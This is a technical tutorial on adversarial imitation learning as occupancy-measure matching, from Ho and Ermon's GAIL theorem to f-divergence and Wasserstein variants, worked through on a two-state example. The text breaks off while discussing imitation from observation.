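# Adversarial imitation learning as occupancy-measure matching, from one agent to several

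## What is an occupancy measure, and what would it mean to copy an expert?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns a task from recorded examples of an expert, human or otherwise, doing it well. Adversarial imitation learning is a family of these methods that pairs the learner with a classifier trained to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and adjusts the learner until the classifier can do no better than guess. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, and later work extended the idea to games where several learners copy several experts at once.

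The method compares two performers' behaviour using the occupancy measure, a concept from the theory of sequential decisions. An occupancy measure is a table of how often a performer reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less.

### States, actions and return

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy is stationary if these probabilities stay the same over time.

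A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future by a factor of $\gamma^t$. The expected return of a policy is the total:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Some papers, including Ho and Ermon's, minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. Reinforcement learning is the search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

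All the single-agent arithmetic below uses a world with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The agent starts in $s_0$. The action "stay" keeps it in its current state, and "go" moves it to the other one. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step in $s_0$, the expert chooses "go" with probability 1/2, independently of its earlier choices. Once in $s_1$, it always chooses "stay".

### Copying actions, or inferring aims

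Reinforcement learning needs a reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing one is hard in practice, and that a learner can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designers never wanted. Showing a robot the task is often easier. The textbook presents two main ways to learn from such demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It often does this by maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrated pairs. The learner never acts in the environment while it trains. In the two-state world, about half the recorded actions in $s_0$ are "go", so the cloned policy chooses "go" there about half the time. After training, a small mistake can bring the learner to a state that no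 demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp. How badly such errors compound depends on the setting, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory with guarantees that do not worsen as the task gets longer.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the expert's aims. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem as finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour optimises. A learner that knew this reward could plan for itself, even in states the expert never visited. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward that is equal everywhere makes the coin-tossing expert optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too; *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) classes such rewards as degenerate.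 Ho and Ermon also object that many of the algorithms run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, which takes a lot of computation, and still produce only a reward, from which the learner must then work out how to act.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng found a way around the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as a car's speed or the position of other cars. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner can then imitate the expert by matching the expert's expected discounted total of each feature, without knowing the weights. The return is the weighted sum of those totals, so equal totals give equal returns whatever the weights are. This guarantee no longer holds if the true reward depends on something other than the listed features.

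Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, consider the longest possible list of features, with one for every state-action pair. Each feature equals 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Any reward function is a weighted sum of these features, and their discounted totals are the occupancy measure.

### Counting discounted visits

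Written out, the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

the expected number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$, where a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit.

The two-state expert is still in $s_0$ at step $t$ with probability $0.5^t$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted visits to $s_0$ sum to $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots = 1/0.55 = 1.818$. Half of these go to each action, which gives 0.909 for "stay" and 0.909 for "go". The discount weights over all steps sum to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the remaining 8.182 is for staying in $s_1$.

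| State and action | Discounted visits | Multiplied by $1-\gamma$ | Share of the state's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, stay | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| $s_0$, go | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| $s_1$, stay | 8.182 | 0.818 | 1 |
| $s_1$, go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third columns show the two scalings in use. The raw measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution. Ho and Ermon, and Syed and colleagues, use the raw version. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), which studies error bounds, uses the normalised one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two differ by a factor of 100, so it matters which one a formula uses.

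Both scalings can be interpreted using the random-length trajectory described in *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose that after each step the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$, which is one in ten here. The raw measure is then the expected undiscounted number of visits to a given pair before the episode ends. The normalised measure is the probability that the last step of the episode falls on that pair.

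The first use of the table is to compute returns. Instead of adding up rewards along time, one can go through the pairs and multiply each pair's reward by its discounted visits:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

A policy's expected return is the inner product of its occupancy measure, which depends only on the policy and the environment, and the table of rewards. If staying in $s_1$ gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expert's return is 8.182. If each "go" gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, its return is −0.909. A learner with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore has the same expected return under every reward function, including the true one, which nobody has specified.

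### Which tables are possible

A learner cannot produce any table it likes, because it has to get to a state before it can act there. The occupancy measures of real policies are exactly the non-negative tables that satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho(s',a').$$

Syed and colleagues call these the Bellman flow constraints. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) read them as a conservation law, like the one for traffic in a road network, in which the mass at a state equals the mass that starts there plus the discounted mass that arrives from preceding state-action pairs. In the example, $s_0$ holds 1.818, because one unit starts there and $0.9 \times 0.909 = 0.818$ arrives from staying. Nothing starts at $s_1$, and $0.9 \times (0.909 + 8.182) = 8.182$ arrives.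 A table with 2.5 in all four cells has the right total of 10, but no policy produces it, because it puts 5 on $s_0$, where the constraint requires $1 + 0.9 \times (2.5 + 2.5) = 5.5$.

From a valid table one can read the policy back. Divide each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

For the expert, dividing each state-action occupancy by the total occupancy of its state gives $0.909/1.818 = 0.5$ for both actions in $s_0$ and $8.182/8.182 = 1$ for staying in $s_1$. These are the action probabilities of the policy used to compute the occupancies.

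That this always works takes a short argument. Let $\rho$ be any table that satisfies the flow constraints, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the division produces. Then

$$\rho(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\left[p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho(s',a')\right].$$

The true occupancy measure of $\pi$ satisfies the same equation, since every visit to a pair either happens at the first step or follows a visit to some pair. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two tables. Subtracting their equations cancels the starting term, so $\delta$ equals $\gamma$ times a redistribution of $\delta$ over the pairs that come next. Redistribution cannot increase the total absolute size of $\delta$, so this total is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the total must be zero, and the tables are the same. Syed and colleagues reach this conclusion from the strict diagonal dominance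 of the matrix in the linear system.

The constraints are linear, so the possible tables form a convex polytope, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and finding the best policy for a known reward becomes a linear program. The return is not linear in the policy's own probabilities. With a reward of 1 for staying in $s_1$, a policy that moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and then stays there earns $9p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 gains 4.74, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 gains about 0.10. Syed and colleagues used the linear form to solve an entire imitation problem as one linear program. On a 24-by-24 grid with 576 reward features, this took 1.86 seconds, compared with 129.87 seconds for a version of an earlier algorithm that solved a new decision problem in every round.

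The flow constraints also account for much of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward shifts every policy's return by the same constant. Along a trajectory, the amount added for each state cancels the discounted amount subtracted on the step before, leaving only the term for the starting state. With $\Phi(s_0) = 0$ and $\Phi(s_1) = 5$, for instance, the reward for staying in $s_1$ rises from 1 to 1.5, the reward for moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ becomes $-4.5$, and the reward for leaving $s_1$ becomes 5. This looks like a different task, but the return of every policy that starts in $s_0$ is unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out the converse for a model in which the expert favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. In that model,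 two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by a term of this kind.

### Copying as matching

Copying an expert can mean reproducing its occupancy measure. This avoids having to choose among rewards. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning implicitly searches for a policy whose occupancy measure matches the expert's.

An exact match is equivalent to perfect behavioural cloning, because the same table implies the same action probabilities wherever the expert goes. The two approaches differ in how they score an imperfect copy. If a learner goes from $s_0$ with probability 0.4 and is otherwise identical to the expert, cloning registers an error only in $s_0$. The occupancy measure also changes in $s_1$, although the learner behaves perfectly there. Staying in $s_0$ rises from 0.909 to 1.304, going falls from 0.909 to 0.870, and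 staying in $s_1$ falls from 8.182 to 7.826. The absolute differences sum to 0.79, which by the inner-product formula is also the most by which the two returns can differ under any reward between −1 and 1. A reward of 1 for staying in $s_0$ and −1 for everything else produces this maximum difference. If the reward is 1 for staying in $s_1$ and 0 for everything else, the learner's return is 0.36 lower than the expert's.

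The table omits some features of behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator decides once, at the start of each episode, either to go at the first step (with probability 10/11) or to stay in $s_0$ for ever (with probability 1/11). Going at once gives 1 discounted visit to "go" and 9 to staying in $s_1$, while never going gives 10 to staying in $s_0$. The weighted averages are 0.909 for "go", 0.909 for staying in $s_0$ and 8.182 for staying in $s_1$, the same as the coin-tossing expert's. Yet this demonstrator never leaves $s_0$ in one episode out of eleven, while the coin-tosser is almost certain to leave within a few steps. The correspondence between tables and policies holds only among stationary policies. The two demonstrators earn the same expected discounted return under any reward defined on single state-action pairs, but the difference between them matters to someone who cares about the worst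 episode.

For states the expert never visits, the division gives zero over zero. If the expert had always stayed in $s_0$, its table would have one entry, 10 for staying in $s_0$, and nothing about $s_1$. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) leaves such states out, since any action there is as good as another. Bergerault and colleagues state the general fact that two policies with equal occupancy measures visit the same states and agree on all of them, but may do anything elsewhere. A lone learner that matches its expert exactly never reaches those other states, so the missing information does no harm, but it becomes a serious problem once there are other players.

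### More than one player

A Markov game extends the decision process to several players who share one state and choose their actions simultaneously. The next state depends on the combination of actions, and each player has their own reward function, which may depend on everyone's actions. A joint policy gives the probability of each combination of actions in each state. Bergerault and colleagues work with product policies, in which each player has an individual policy and, given the state, draws an action independently of the others. The occupancy measure is defined as before, with the joint action in place of the single action.

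Two people meet head-on in a narrow corridor. At each step, each person sidesteps to their own right or left. If both choose right or both choose left, they pass, each gets a reward of 1, and the interaction ends. Otherwise, they are still face to face and try again. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

A best response is a policy that maximises one player's return while the other players' policies stay fixed. Fixing them turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the remaining player. If the other player always steps right, the best response is to step right too, which gives a return of 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can increase their return by changing only their own policy.

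"Both always step right" and "both always step left" are Nash equilibria of the corridor. In a third, both people toss a coin at every step. Against a coin-tosser, every choice has an even chance of getting past, so neither person can do better by changing. Each expects a return $V$ that satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V$, so $V \approx 0.909$. Both would do better by settling on a side together, but an equilibrium only requires that neither can gain by changing alone. If one always steps right and the other always steps left, they block each other forever and get a return of 0. Either could get 1 by switching sides, so this is not an equilibrium.

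## Why does adversarial imitation amount to matching occupancy measures?

Ho and Ermon began with a two-stage procedure that infers a cost from one expert's behaviour and then runs reinforcement learning on that cost. They worked out that the resulting policy minimises a certain distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. One can therefore minimise the distance directly, without inferring a cost first. The classifier comes in later, as one way of measuring the distance.

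### The inference problem

To narrow down the many costs that fit the same behaviour, Ho and Ermon use a version of inverse reinforcement learning from Ziebart and colleagues that adds a bonus for randomness, the causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

We write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the expected discounted sum along a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}_E$ for the same sum under the expert's policy. The two-state expert from the previous section has entropy $\log 2 = 0.693$ in $s_0$, where it tosses a coin, and zero in $s_1$, where it always stays. Its expected discounted number of visits to $s_0$ is $1.818$, so its causal entropy is $1.818 \times 0.693 = 1.26$.

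Reinforcement learning on a cost $c$ now means finding the policy that minimises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)$. With the entropy bonus, the only optimal policy in the two-state world when the cost is zero everywhere is to choose by coin toss in both states, so zero cost no longer explains the expert's behaviour.

The inference stage looks for a cost under which the expert does well compared with the best alternative:

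$$\tilde c \in \arg\max_c\; \left[\min_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)\right) - \mathbb{E}_E[c] - \psi(c)\right]$$

The cost can be any table with one number per state-action pair. With that much freedom it would overfit a small set of demonstrations, so Ho and Ermon add a convex regulariser $\psi$, which penalises some cost tables more than others and may rule some out with an infinite penalty.

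The theorem needs one more definition. The convex conjugate of $\psi$ is

$$\psi^*(x) = \sup_c\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c).$$

If $x$ is a table of differences between two occupancy measures, $\psi^*(x)$ is the largest difference in total cost that any cost table can produce, after subtracting the penalty on that table. Ho and Ermon's theorem is that reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ returns the policy that solves

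$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure.

### The proof

The proof first replaces policies with occupancy measures. Expected cost is already linear in $\rho$. With $\rho(s)$ for the total of state $s$, the entropy can also be written in terms of $\rho$, because dividing by that total recovers the policy:

$$\bar H(\rho) = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\left[\log \rho(s) - \log \rho(s,a)\right]$$

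This function is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different tables has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. The reason is the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers,

$$(x+y)\log\frac{x+y}{X+Y} \le x \log\frac{x}{X} + y\log\frac{y}{Y},$$

with equality only if $x/X = y/Y$. Take $x$ and $y$ to be the two tables' weighted entries for a pair, and $X$ and $Y$ the weighted totals for its state. Summing over pairs gives concavity. Equality would require both tables to have the same action probabilities in every state that both visit. But both start from the same distribution, so they would agree at the first step, reach the same states at the second, agree there too, and so on. They would be the same table.

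Now put everything into one function of a table and a cost:

$$L(\rho,c) = -\bar H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a}\left(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\right)c(s,a)$$

The inference stage computes $\max_c \min_\rho L$. The matching problem is $\min_\rho \max_c L$, because maximising over $c$ first turns the last two terms into $\psi^*(\rho - \rho_E)$. In general the first value can be smaller than the second. Here they are equal by a minimax theorem, because $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, and the flow constraints make the set of possible tables convex and compact. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) also uses a minimax theorem, Sion's, to swap the minimum and maximum in a model of very large populations.

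Let $\rho_A$ be the solution of the matching problem. Then

$$\min_\rho L(\rho,\tilde c) \;\le\; L(\rho_A,\tilde c) \;\le\; \max_c L(\rho_A,c).$$

The left end is the max-min value and the right end is the min-max value. They are equal, so the middle term equals both, and $(\rho_A, \tilde c)$ is a saddle point, where $\rho_A$ minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$ and $\tilde c$ maximises $L(\rho_A,\cdot)$. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ also minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$, since the terms it leaves out do not depend on $\rho$. This function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser, and reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ returns the same table $\rho_A$.

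An occupancy measure doesn't determine the policy at states that are never visited. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this problem by assuming that an episode can start in any state.

### Costs as prices

The last term of $L$ multiplies $c(s,a)$ by the learner's visits to each state-action pair minus the expert's, and sums over all pairs. Maximizing this sum minus the penalty $\psi$ over $c$ tends to raise $c$ on pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert and lower it on pairs that the learner visits less often. The learner then shifts its visits from pairs where $c$ is high to pairs where it is low. At the saddle point, no change to $c$ would increase the sum minus $\psi$.

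Suppose that $\psi(c)$ is half the sum of the squared costs. Setting the objective's derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = \rho_\pi - \rho_E$, so the cost of each state-action pair is the learner's discounted visits minus the expert's. Take a learner in the two-state world that always picks "go" in $s_0$ and then stays in $s_1$. It makes 1 discounted visit to "go" and 9 to staying in $s_1$, against the expert's 0.909 and 8.182, and it never stays in $s_0$, which the expert does 0.909 times. The costs are 0.091 for going, 0.818 for staying in $s_1$ and $-0.909$ for staying in $s_0$, where the negative cost rewards the action the learner neglects.

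For other smooth regularisers the rule is $\nabla\psi(c) = \rho_\pi - \rho_E$. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives it for rewards, where the sign flips, and also proves a bound. If $\psi$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the distance between the current reward table and the final one is at most $1/\mu$ times the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The reward table therefore converges as the learner's occupancy measure approaches the expert's.

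### From no penalty to a classifier

The choice of $\psi$ determines how the mismatch between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ is measured. If $\psi$ is constant, the costs are unrestricted, so any mismatch can produce an arbitrarily large difference in expected cost. $\psi^*$ is then infinite except at zero, and the only solution is $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$. Ho and Ermon describe inverse reinforcement learning as the dual of this exact matching problem, with the costs as Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint $\rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$. The older algorithms that solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate cost are then a form of dual ascent, alternating between solving that problem and adjusting the multipliers.

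The entropy bonus makes the optimal policy for any finite cost table take every action with positive probability, but the two-state expert never leaves $s_1$. So no finite table reproduces the expert exactly, and the best cost for leaving $s_1$ is infinite. The expert still solves the matching problem, but the inference stage only approaches the expert as the cost of leaving $s_1$ rises. This doesn't contradict Ho and Ermon's statement, because their statement starts from a cost that solves the inference problem, and no such cost exists here.

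The opposite extreme is to allow only a small class $\mathcal{C}$ of costs. Let $\psi$ be zero on the class and infinite outside it, which makes it an indicator function. The conjugate becomes

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_E[c]\right),$$

the learner's worst excess cost over the class. This is apprenticeship learning, with an entropy bonus added. Abbeel and Ng's class contains the weighted sums of known features whose weights have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the maximum is then the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of expected feature totals. Syed and his co-authors used weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum is then the excess on the single worst feature.

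A small class keeps the problem manageable, but it can miss large differences. Suppose the only feature in the two-state world is "the agent is in $s_1$". A learner that always moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and leaves $s_1$ with probability 1/9, matches the expert exactly on this feature, with 8.182 discounted visits to $s_1$. But it makes 2.727 discounted moves between the states where the expert makes 0.909, so if each move costs 1, it incurs three times the expert's cost.

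Ho and Ermon's experiments show both outcomes. With four demonstrations of a simulated one-legged hopper, matching expected features scored 3,572, compared with the expert's 3,571. On a four-legged "ant", it scored −2,053, while random actions scored −70 and the expert 4,228. The experiment does not separate the effects of the cost class and the optimisation, so the optimisation may explain part of that failure.

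Their own regulariser allows every cost that is negative everywhere and charges for it according to the expert's visits:

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\, g(c(s,a)), \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1-e^x)$$

The penalty $g$ is smallest at $x = \log \tfrac12$. It grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0, the upper limit on costs, so giving an expert pair a cost near 0 incurs a large penalty. As $x$ decreases toward $-\infty$, $g$ grows only about as fast as $|x|$.

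To find the conjugate, substitute $g$ into the definition. The terms $-\rho_E c$ and $+\rho_E c$ cancel, and for each pair there remains

$$\sup_{c<0}\; \rho_\pi\, c + \rho_E \log(1-e^c).$$

Write $c = \log D$ with $D$ between 0 and 1, and sum over the pairs:

$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\left[\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_E \log(1-D)\right]$$

This is the usual logarithmic loss, with its sign flipped, for a classifier that outputs the probability $D$ that a pair came from the learner. The discriminator is therefore another way to write the cost table, with $\log D$ as the cost of each pair.

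### The optimal discriminator

The maximum can be found one pair at a time. The derivative of $\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_E \log(1-D)$ is $\rho_\pi/D - \rho_E/(1-D)$, and it vanishes at

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}.$$

If the learner and the expert visit a pair equally often, $D^*$ is one half. Putting $D^*$ back into the score, with $m = (\rho_\pi + \rho_E)/2$, gives

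$$D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) - \frac{\log 4}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two KL terms the Jensen-Shannon divergence, though the usual definition is half that sum. The GAIL objective is this divergence minus $\lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ is an entropy weight. Because the divergence is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal, the objective can in principle lead to an exact copy without infinite penalties for imperfect matches.

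For the learner that always goes, the discriminator is as follows.

| State and action | Learner's visits | Expert's visits | $D^*$ | Cost $\log D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, stay | 0 | 0.909 | 0 | $-\infty$ |
| $s_0$, go | 1 | 0.909 | 0.524 | −0.65 |
| $s_1$, stay | 9 | 8.182 | 0.524 | −0.65 |

Neither the learner nor the expert ever leaves $s_1$, so $D^*$ is undefined for that action. The learner minimizes cost, so the infinitely low cost of staying in $s_0$ gives it an incentive to take the one action it has neglected. A trained classifier never outputs exactly 0, so this cost is finite in practice. If the learner goes with probability 0.9 instead of 1, $D^*$ for staying in $s_0$ is 0.108 and the cost is −2.23, still well below the −0.65 of the other two pairs. Once the learner stays or goes with equal probability, $D^*$ is one half on all three pairs, so they all have the same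 cost.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the discriminator at that end point, which gives one half everywhere, is useless as a cost function. A new learner trained on it from scratch would learn nothing, because every policy that keeps to those pairs has the same cost. GAIL's costs guide the learner while a mismatch remains, and they should not be taken for the expert's aims.

### Other distances

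Nothing in the theorem singles out Jensen-Shannon. An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio, $D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum q\, f(p/q)$, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give the regulariser that produces any of them:

$$\psi(c) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\left[f^*(c(s,a)) - c(s,a)\right]$$

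Substituting into the conjugate gives $\sup_c\, \rho_\pi c - \rho_E f^*(c)$ for each pair. This equals $\rho_E f(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, because taking the conjugate twice returns $f$. The maximising cost is $f'(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, the general form of the optimal critic in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022).

In practice, one trains the same classifier, reads off the log ratio $\ell = \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ and converts it into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the conversions. The last two columns of the table below apply them to the two-state learner that goes with probability 0.9. AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and FAIRL is Ghasemipour and colleagues' variant of it. The last row is a heuristic version of GAIL.

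| Divergence | Method | Reward | Neglected pair ($\ell = 2.11$) | Overused pairs ($\ell = -0.08$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 2.23 | 0.65 |
| Reverse KL, from learner to expert | AIRL | $\ell$ | 2.11 | −0.08 |
| Forward KL, from expert to learner | FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | −17.5 | 0.08 |
| An f-divergence without a name | GAIL-heuristic | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −0.11 | −0.74 |

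Three of the four rewards favour the neglected action, but FAIRL's penalises it heavily. FAIRL's reward, averaged over the learner's visits, equals minus the forward KL divergence. However, a reinforcement learning step holds the reward fixed while the policy changes, so it doesn't follow the gradient of that divergence. The derivative of minus the divergence with respect to the learner's visits is $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, which is positive and largest (8.27) on the neglected pair. Chirra and colleagues report the argument that FAIRL makes a policy expand gradually until it covers the expert's behaviour, but from this starting point it would do the reverse. A reward derived from a divergence therefore doesn't necessarily move the policy in a direction that reduces that divergence.

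Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that the choice of divergence matters when the expert has several distinct ways of doing the task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. They find that cloning and GAIL often interpolate between the two, and they recommend reverse KL, which tends to settle on one. Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning when there are few demonstrations. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence between action probabilities in the expert's states, so it differs from AIRL both in its divergence and in ignoring which states the learner visits. In their experiments, most of the adversarial methods' advantage came from matching the states the expert visits.

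Other methods use data to make this choice. In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) learn the f-divergence along with the policy, and report better policies than with fixed divergences on six simulated control tasks. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to propose and recombine reward conversions in an evolutionary search, keeping those whose trained policies came closest to the expert. The resulting conversion outperformed the human-designed ones on tasks outside the search. But the search did not require the conversion to come from an f-divergence, so the theory above no longer covers it, and Chirra and colleagues accept the loss of convergence guarantees.

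Another family keeps the indicator regulariser but enlarges the class of costs it allows. If the class contains the negative of each of its members, the worst excess cost is an integral probability metric, the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's expectations of any function in the class. Xiao and colleagues go through the main cases. All costs between −1 and 1 give the total variation distance, defined as the sum of absolute differences. A ball in a kernel space, a space of smooth functions with a convenient notion of size, gives the maximum mean discrepancy. Costs that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between state-action pairs give the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total distance the learner's visits must be moved to match the expert's.

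The Wasserstein distance has an advantage over the Jensen-Shannon divergence in continuous spaces. If a robot's arm is never exactly where the expert's was, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum whether the arm is off by a millimetre or a metre, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the arm gets closer. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) prefers the Wasserstein distance to f-divergences for this reason, but notes that it is hard to compute because computing it means solving a constrained linear program.

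Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, argue for this family in terms of return. They assume only that the class includes the expert's true reward. Then, in a task of $T$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1, a learner that solves their version of the matching game to within $\epsilon$ earns at most $2\epsilon T$ less than the expert. This is Abbeel and Ng's 2004 argument with a richer class of functions, and it has the same weakness that nobody can check whether the true reward is in the class.

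### Matching without actions

A video shows where a person's limbs go but not the forces in the joints. If actions such as these forces are missing, the cost can depend only on what the demonstrations record.

Sun and Ma (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, replace $D(s,a)$ with $D(s)$. Summing over actions then leaves the same classifier score for state visits alone, and at its optimum the learner is in each state as often as the expert. They justify the replacement by assuming that the reward depends mainly on the state. Without that assumption, matching state visits does little to ensure that the learner behaves like the expert. For example, the learner above that shuttles between $s_0$ and $s_1$ visits each state exactly as often as the expert. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Learning from Observation*, give another example,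 in which the expert walks clockwise round a circle and the learner walks anticlockwise. Matching states can still be sensible when the learner's body cannot reproduce the expert's movements from one state to the next.

Pairs of successive states, $(s,s')$, carry more information, enough to distinguish both the shuttling learner and the anticlockwise one from the expert. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, use costs $c(s,s')$ and extend the duality to them, with the state-transition occupancy measure in place of $\rho$. Several policies can share one such measure, so matching it no longer determines a unique policy. They accept this because they care about the effect of the actions, not the actions themselves. They also drop the entropy term for simplicity, which removes the strict concavity that forced the two answers in the proof to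 coincide. The matching policy is still optimal for the inferred cost, but other policies can be optimal too.

How much is lost by not seeing the actions has an exact answer. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, prove that

$$D_{KL}\left(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\right) = D_{KL}\left(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\right) + D_{KL}\left(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\right).$$

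Both sides come from splitting the divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over triples $(s,a,s')$. On the left, the next state adds nothing because the learner and the expert act in the same environment. The last term on the right, which Yang and colleagues call the inverse dynamics disagreement, measures how much the learner's and the expert's distributions over actions differ, given a transition from $s$ to $s'$.

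If only one action can produce each transition, as in the two-state world, the disagreement is zero, and matching transitions is as good as matching actions. If we add a third action, "leap", which also changes the state but takes more effort, a learner that leaps whenever the expert goes would still match every transition.

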